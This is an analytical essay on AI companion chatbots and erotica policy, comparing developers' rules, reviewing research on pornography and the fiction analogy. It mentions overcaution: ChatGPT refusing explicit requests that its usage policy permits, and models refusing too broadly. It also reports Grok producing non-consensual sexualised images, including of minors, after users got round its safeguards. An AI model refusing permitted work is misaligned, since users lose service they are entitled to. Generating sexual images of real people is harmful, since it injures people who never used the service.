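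The developer would then watch for signs that use is doing harm. Hours of use alone are a poor guide, since a disabled man with few visitors may talk to a companion all day and be better off for it. A sharp rise in use, lost sleep, cancelled plans or a user saying they want to stop but can't would be better signs. Even a fairly good signal will mostly flag users who aren't dependent. Suppose that 2 per cent of a million users are dependent, and that the signal catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 16,000 dependent users and 98,000 others, so only about one in seven flagged users will be dependent.

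With so many false alarms, the response should be mild. The companion could ask how things are going, show the user her weekly hours and offer a limit that she can set or lift herself. Lockouts would needlessly cut off six people for every one they might help. If a user is in immediate danger of suicide, however, the companion should bring in human help even at the risk of being wrong. All this requires the company to look at very intimate conversations, so it should keep the signal and discard the details wherever it can.

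A companion chatbot that encourages human contact by telling a lonely woman every evening to make friends will soon annoy her. It could instead remember that her sister is visiting on Sunday and ask about the visit on Monday, or help her write to someone she has lost touch with. Li's trial with the new students suggests that even a randomly chosen person can ease loneliness in a way that a supportive chatbot can't. But if the woman has thought about it and prefers the chatbot's company, a defender of autonomy would say the companion should drop the subject.

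Before anyone becomes attached to the service, the company also needs a plan for ending it. It could close a risky feature to new users while existing users keep it, as Replika eventually did. If the feature is too dangerous for that, the company could give several weeks' notice, reduce access in steps, let users export their data in a usable form and keep old conversations available to read. But if a companion has begun to encourage self-harm, the company should stop it at once and offer support afterwards. A regulator could require companies to set aside money for these measures in advance, since companies in financial trouble are the least able to carry them out.

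## Erotica and other mature content

Developers often put erotic role-play, explicit fiction and sexual images under one heading, such as "adult content", sometimes along with graphic violence. These four kinds of material put different people at risk, so they need different safeguards. For example, when Replika removed erotic role-play, many users mourned because they had lost part of a relationship. Refusing to write a short story with explicit sex between two invented adults would not cause that kind of loss.

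### Who could be harmed

Written erotica seldom puts anyone at risk except its reader. It can do more harm if the reader is a child or if the story is about a real person, such as a colleague. An age check and a rule that every character must be a fictional adult would prevent most of this harm while restricting adult readers very little.

In sexual role-play with a persistent character, users take part as themselves and the chatbot plays a lover who remembers earlier conversations. Users may become dependent on it, as with any companion chatbot, and the same safeguards would help, such as letting them leave without pressure. Role-play is also hard to keep within bounds because the user and the chatbot improvise it together. Becher notes reports that thousands of people have used chatbots to act out the sexual assault of minors. Both sides of the dispute would have chatbots refuse such role-play.

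Most people who write about their AI companions don't write mainly about sex. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used three language models to sort 5,504 Reddit posts from companion forums. Of the 970 posts mainly about the user's relationship with a chatbot, 73 (7.5 per cent) were mainly about sexual role-play. Companionship and romance each accounted for about 46 per cent. These figures don't measure how many users role-play, because some forums ban explicit posts, people may not want to discuss sex with strangers, and each post could have only one main topic. But they suggest that a developer could ban erotica and still have many users who are attached to its chatbot.

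Sexual images can harm someone who has never used the service. If a man uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks the assistant to undress her, warning him or limiting his daily use does not protect her. The assistant has to refuse to sexualise any real person, so that the image is never made. Images of wholly invented adults are closer to written erotica, but a developer that allows them needs a reliable way to tell an invented face from a real one.

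Graphic violence in fiction is the most familiar of the four, since crime and war novels are full of it. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (2019), Kühn and colleagues had adults play a violent game, a peaceful game or no game for two months, and found no significant rise in aggression among those who played the violent one. A violent story is more dangerous if it contains working instructions, threatens a real person or reaches someone who is thinking about suicide. A safe completion works well when the risk is working instructions, because a novelist can write a convincing poisoning without including a usable method.

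### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI started relaxing its written rules in early 2025. Under that year's Model Spec, quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". OpenAI classed erotica and gore as sensitive material that its models could produce in suitable contexts. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT in December, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*, anyone whose age the company couldn't confirm would get the settings for teenagers.

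OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January its advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the feature. One member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. In March OpenAI delayed the launch again to work on higher priorities, then shelved it indefinitely later that month. It said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

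Press reports give four reasons why OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT, and they don't apply equally to all mature content. One is that OpenAI's advisers feared users would form unhealthy attachments. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The risk of attachment is a serious objection to an erotic chatbot partner that remembers the user, but a weak objection to a short erotic story.

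OpenAI's age checks misclassified roughly one minor in ten as an adult, which is a problem for both explicit stories and sexual role-play. A 16-year-old can already find explicit stories free online, so one more source changes little. But a chatbot that plays an attentive sexual partner and is available all night would be much newer, and harder to give up.

The technical problem does apply to written fiction. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sex, and its engineers struggled to make them write about it reliably. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. That is a good reason to delay a product, though better training might solve the problem.

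Investors objected that the feature would put OpenAI's reputation at risk for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that this objection may have been the deciding factor in shelving it. If so, the decision is better evidence about the market for erotica than about its dangers.

In September 2026, OpenAI had neither cancelled adult mode nor set a launch date for it, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The Brazilian newspaper added that ChatGPT would discuss sexual health and relationships but could still refuse explicit requests. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, do not list consensual erotica about adults among the forbidden uses. An adult can therefore ask for an explicit scene without breaking any rule on that list and still get a refusal. *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a user's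 post on OpenAI's forum from soon after Altman's announcement, makes much the same complaint.

### What Grok's users did

xAI, which makes Grok, went the other way. In July 2025 it introduced animated companions, including an anime-style character with sexual features. In December it gave all users tools to generate and edit images, and people on the social network X soon began asking Grok to undress photographs of women and girls. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes millions of sexualised images made without consent, some of them of minors. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued, and their complaint describes how abusers used one girl's school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

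Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and xAI responded to the outcry by limiting image generation to paying customers. Requiring payment may make abusers easier to trace, but Virginia argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies under their consumer-protection laws on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It also alleges that Grok's standing instructions told it to "assume good intent" and said that the word "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. According to the complaint, users could still make sexualized images through a separate app and website after X announced restrictions in January.

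xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replies that the people who made these images broke its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes the company as saying that it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections. It says they are now designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. The courts have yet to decide which account is right.

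The scandal doesn't discredit allowing erotica about invented adults, because it harmed people who hadn't chosen to take part, and harm reduction never covered that kind of harm. "Assume good intent" can be a reasonable instruction for an assistant that writes fiction, since a reader who lies about his motives mostly affects himself. When an assistant edits photographs, the same instruction leaves someone else to suffer the consequences of the lie.

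But the case also counts against allowing some kinds of content with safeguards. If a service gets 10 million requests for sexual images a month, 2 per cent of them involve a real person, and a filter stops 99 per cent of those, the service will still produce 2,000 sexual images of real people a month. A developer that refuses all sexual images will make mistakes too, but its model doesn't have to determine whether the person shown is real. Refusing all sexual images is therefore much easier to defend than refusing all erotic stories.

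Grok's history also supports the suspicion that a company will neglect safeguards that drive users away. Dupré reports that Musk praised X's growth while the images were spreading. A developer that advertises its product as having fewer limits than others has a weak incentive to enforce the limits it keeps.

### What the main developers allow

The leading companies differ most over consensual erotica. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of September 2025 forbids explicit sexual content, including erotic chat. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 forbids material made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allows exceptions for art and education. Mustafa Suleyman said Microsoft would not provide erotica, and the company has published no exception.

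| Developer | Erotica about consenting adults | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Not on the list of forbidden uses, but ChatGPT may refuse | No sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content or sexualising of minors |
| xAI (January 2025) | Allowed within the law | No pornographic likenesses of real people or sexualising of children |
| Anthropic (September 2025) | Forbidden | No sexual exploitation of children |
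| Google (December 2024) | Forbidden, with exceptions for art and education | No non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| Microsoft (October 2025) | Not offered | – |

xAI had therefore banned pornographic images of real people almost a year before Grok's users made them in huge numbers. Its written rule was much like its competitors' rules, so the failure lay in the product.

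OpenAI's ban on using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" also leaves some cases unclear. It plainly covers a fake nude of a real woman, but it is much harder to tell whether it covers a novel in which a character survives a rape.

For teenagers, OpenAI does separate stories from role-play. The rules it added in December 2025 bar immersive romantic role-play and first-person sexual or violent role-play, according to GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*. However, some of the teen version's safeguards did not work as promised when Common Sense Media tested them, as Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

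A refusal can include help, even for requests that every developer refuses. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, which the company released in November 2026 together with measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to support.

On 2 November 2026, Apple told developers that an app offering a virtual companion with "sexual or romantic content" must carry an 18+ rating, even if the companion is only a small part of the app. Developers have to declare such features by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). Apple has not said how it will rate particular services such as Replika.

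The rating leaves adults free to use these apps. Its protection for teenagers depends on how well Apple knows a device owner's age, and it doesn't cover websites. It treats romance and sex alike, which makes sense for minors because a teenager can become dependent on a companion that never mentions sex.

Developers might be less willing to add erotic partners to general assistants, since a single romantic feature could make the whole app 18+ and shut out teenagers who use it for homework. They could instead put the feature in a separate app, which would also reduce induced use because people would have to go looking for it.

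### What pornography and erotica do to adults

Most research on adults concerns pornographic videos and pictures. In *Pornography Consumption and Satisfaction* (2017), Wright and colleagues combined 50 studies of more than 50,000 people. Men who used pornography tended to be less satisfied with their relationships and sex lives, but the analysis found no such link for women. Pornography use was not related to how satisfied people were with their bodies or themselves.

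*Till Porn Do Us Part?* (Perry and Schleifer, 2018) followed married Americans over several years. About 11 per cent of those who started using pornography between two surveys had divorced by the next, compared with 6 per cent of those who hadn't. The direction of cause is hard to establish, because pornography may have damaged some marriages, but people in failing marriages may also be more likely to start using it.

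Experiments avoid that problem, though they usually measure only brief effects. A 1989 experiment found that men reported less love for their partners after looking at nude centrefolds. Balzarini and colleagues repeated it three times with larger samples and did not find the effect (*Does exposure to erotica reduce attraction and love for romantic partners in men?*, 2017). Their result casts doubt on an immediate effect of nude pictures but can't rule out an effect of years of use.

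Researchers also disagree about whether pornography is linked to sexual aggression. Ferguson and Hartley (2022), in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, found no convincing link for non-violent pornography and a weak correlation for violent pornography, which might arise because aggressive men choose it. An earlier review by Wright and colleagues found a link between pornography and sexual aggression in general, which was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression.

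People's own reports of addiction are hard to interpret. Grubbs and colleagues (2019), in *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, found that people who disapprove of pornography but use it anyway are especially likely to think they are addicted, however much they use. A developer that counted these reports as harm could end up measuring its users' guilt.

There is much less evidence about written erotica. *Fiction or Not?* (2014) found that young women who had read *Fifty Shades of Grey* were more likely than others to report an abusive partner or signs of disordered eating. The study measured reading and these outcomes at the same time, so it can't show that the novel led to either outcome. Some women may have read it because the relationship in it resembled their own.

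As of December 2026, no published study appears to isolate the effect of interactive sexual material made by AI. The research that NCOSE cites against erotic chatbots groups romantic and sexual tools together. The OpenAI and MIT trial assigned people to have personal conversations, but not sexual ones. Replika's removal of erotic role-play shows how losing the feature affected users who were already attached, not how having it affects people.

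A trial could separate the two possible causes by randomly giving adult volunteers one of four products: ordinary stories, erotic stories, a persistent companion without sex, or a persistent companion with it. Let *S* be 1 if the material is sexual and 0 if not, and let *P* be 1 if the character persists. The outcome, such as dependence after six months, is then

outcome = *a* + *b* × *S* + *c* × *P* + *e* × *S* × *P*

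Here *a* is the result for ordinary stories, *b* is the effect of sexual material in stories, *c* is the effect of a persistent character without sex, and *e* is any further effect of combining sexual material with a persistent character. OpenAI's advisers were worried mainly about *c* and *e*. If the trial found that both were large and *b* was close to zero, a developer would have good reason to permit erotic stories while still refusing to provide erotic partners. OpenAI said it was waiting for long-term research, and a trial like this would be more useful to it than another survey of people who already have AI partners.

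### Whether a chatbot is like a novel

Supporters of permission often compare AI erotica to novels and games, which adults may buy freely. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues explore the comparison using the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of fiction as a game of make-believe that relies on a *prop*. The prop might be a cup that a child uses as a stethoscope, or the text of a novel. For a chatbot user, it is the text the chatbot produces. The user can feel real emotion without believing that the character exists. One woman with a chatbot partner said it was "kind of like reading romance books".

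On this view, people who love a chatbot aren't necessarily deluded. But fiction can be dangerous. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported suicides among young men who identified with its hero, and Leipzig banned the book.

Voinea and colleagues compare novels, games and chatbots by how much control the creator keeps, whether the fiction changes, how active the user is, and whether the experience ends. They treat chatbots as a single group, but the comparison comes out differently when one-off stories are separated from persistent characters.

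| | Novel | One erotic story from an assistant | Persistent erotic character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control after release | Almost none | Company can change the model and monitor use | Company can change the model and monitor use |
| The fiction | Fixed | Made to order, then fixed | Changes with every message |
| The user's part | Reads it | Requests it, then reads it | Takes part as himself |
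| The end | Last page | Last line | None built in |

A persistent character has almost nothing in common with a novel, unlike a one-off story, which resembles one in most respects. Voinea and colleagues call chatbots "leaky" fiction because their design blurs the boundary with real life. A companion's messages arrive in the same kind of window as a friend's, and the companion may ask about the user's actual day. Chapters in novels and loading screens in games remind people that they are entering or leaving a fiction. A developer could give role-play similar markers, such as a title and a scene that ends.

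The comparison also affects who is responsible. Voinea and colleagues hold that a creator is responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and acted to prevent. Goethe couldn't alter the copies he had sold or see how people read them. A game company can watch for harmful patterns among its players and change the rules. An AI company can also monitor individual conversations, so it has more responsibility than either.

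A developer is answerable for an erotic companion that deepens a user's isolation, because it could foresee that risk and reduce it. The developer has just as much control over an erotic story but has little reason, based on the evidence, to expect the story to harm an adult reader. The analogy to fiction is therefore a good argument for permitting erotic stories but not erotic companions.

### Two policies for adult written fiction

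Under a harm-reduction policy, adults would turn on erotic fiction themselves, and the assistant would never suggest it. The assistant would write only about invented adults. It would stay a narrator, finish each story, and not carry characters into later conversations unless the user was clearly continuing a manuscript. The developer would also keep as little data as possible about users' requests, since a leaked list of sexual fantasies could do more damage than the stories.

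Critics can fairly object that this boundary won't hold. A reader who likes a character can turn the story into role-play by asking the assistant to continue the scene and address him by name. After a month of such scenes, he may have the erotic companion that the policy was meant to exclude, and the developer may earn more from him. The developer can train the model to return to narration and test whether it does. But models tend to follow such rules less reliably in long conversations, and some legitimate fiction is written in the second person. Developers should therefore publish how often their models' stories turn into role-play, and narrow the permission if they can't keep the rate low.

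Under a refusal policy, the assistant would write a love story but leave out any explicit scenes. It would still discuss sexual health and help with a serious novel in which sex or abuse matters to the plot. It would explain that the company has chosen not to offer erotica, without implying that the user had done something wrong.

A ban on erotica denies adults a lawful product although nobody has shown that the product harms them. If the company refuses for the reader's own good, that is hard paternalism. The ban will also affect people the company didn't mean to restrict, such as a romance novelist or a survivor writing about an assault. Models often refuse too broadly, so promised exceptions for serious work may not help them much.

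A company that refuses to write erotica simply because it doesn't want to sell it can't fairly be accused of paternalism. Other people have already written more erotic fiction than anyone could read, so the refusal neither deprives readers of much nor protects them from much. A developer whose model can't yet write a sex scene without straying into incest has a better reason to refuse until it fixes the model.
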